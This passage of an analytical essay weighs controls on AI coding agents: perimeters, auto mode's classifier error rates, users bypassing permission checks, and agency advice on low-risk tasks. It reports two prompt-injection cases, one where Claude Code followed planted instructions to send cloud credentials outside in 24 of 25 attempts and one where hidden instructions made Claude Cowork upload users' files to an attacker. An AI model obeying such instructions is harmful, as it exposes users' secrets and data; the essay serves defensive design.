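Some controls give an agent more freedom overall. Anthropic argues that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its supervision, because the agent can do only limited damage while nobody is watching. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews their work in the morning. Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The most productive developers may have adopted it first, though, and a count of changes doesn't measure their value.

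The argument is convincing where the limits cover the likely harm and someone can undo the agent's work. The manufacturer could let the procurement agent draft payments overnight, because the agent can't release them and a clerk can delete the bad drafts at nine. Letting the agent send letters to suppliers overnight would be much riskier.

Hard limits also work where supervision fails. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so a check on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network access would have prevented this.

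But a perimeter may have an unnoticed gap. Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic has since closed this gap. A company that trusted the perimeter enough to stop watching the agent might have learned of such a leak very late.

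### Why people switch controls off

People may turn off a control that interrupts them too often. Anthropic found that 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Before the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, its engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a refusal after the change, but doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct.

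Managers add to the pressure. Fisher describes leaders who need to show a return on their AI spending, and early deployments that put new features ahead of security. In a comment on his post, the identity project Atsign observed that each bad habit began as the fastest way to get an agent working.

Default settings may therefore matter more than written advice. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An operator that changes the default for everyone will have some users who used to bypass every check and others who read each request carefully. Auto mode is a clear improvement for the first group, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for the second. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

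### The advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, yet observe that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities". Their observation is better evidence than vendors' customer stories because the agencies don't sell agents, but the stories describe similar reliance on agents. Adobe's agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

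These accounts show that some organisations already go beyond the advice, but not how many. Few independent figures show how risky agents' work is. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey didn't measure this, but it found agents that organisations hadn't known about, which suggests that many organisations couldn't tell whether they were following the advice.

A strict reading of the advice would rule out the manufacturer's procurement agent, but a task's risk depends partly on the controls around it. An agent that can only draft capped payments to accounts on file is much less dangerous than one that can release them. The agencies also want designers to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own, which a company can enforce through permissions. But this looser reading lets a manager who wants an agent call almost any task low-risk once it has some control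 attached. The manufacturer should therefore judge the risk by what would happen if the control failed.

### Real trade-offs and poor design

The tests by Davidovich and colleagues offer a way to tell an unavoidable loss of performance from a design fault. Before looking at the agents' results, the researchers checked whether each task's published solution still worked under the strictest policy. It worked for 50 of the 89 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For 32 others, the published solution failed but the researchers could write a permitted one, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution.

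Only those seven force a choice between following the policy and completing the task. Much of the loss on the 32 should be avoidable, because engineers could install a missing tool in advance or tell the agent about the limits, which the researchers had deliberately hidden. One apparent loss came largely from the benchmark's own test. No agent passed the original version, but 80.6% of attempts passed once the test accepted a tool installed in a permitted folder.

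Unused permissions are another design fault, since the agent can do its work without them. *Aletheia* (2026) finds them by running a coding task with all the requested permissions, then running it again with one removed. If the result is still correct, the agent probably didn't need that permission. Checking ten permissions takes at least 11 runs per task, and the method can make a permission look unnecessary when it is needed only in rare cases. The manufacturer could still use it to discover that its agent has never needed to edit supplier records.

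Asking people to approve trivial actions, such as reading a harmless file, is also poor design because it wastes their attention. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Some of the plan rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people do push back when a question is worth their attention.

Auto mode's results show a trade-off between missing actions that go too far and blocking ordinary ones. Its fast first stage missed 6.6% of the actions that went too far and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In a run of 200 harmless calls, a person who reviewed every blocked action would spend eight and a half minutes with the first stage alone, and less than half a minute with both. A better model could improve both rates, but the operator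 would still have to choose which error to tolerate. Missing a few mistakes is acceptable when an agent labels invoices, but the extra eight minutes of review are worthwhile when it makes payments.

Some controls also work by delaying an action. When an employee phones a supplier to confirm a new bank account, the payment has to wait until someone answers.
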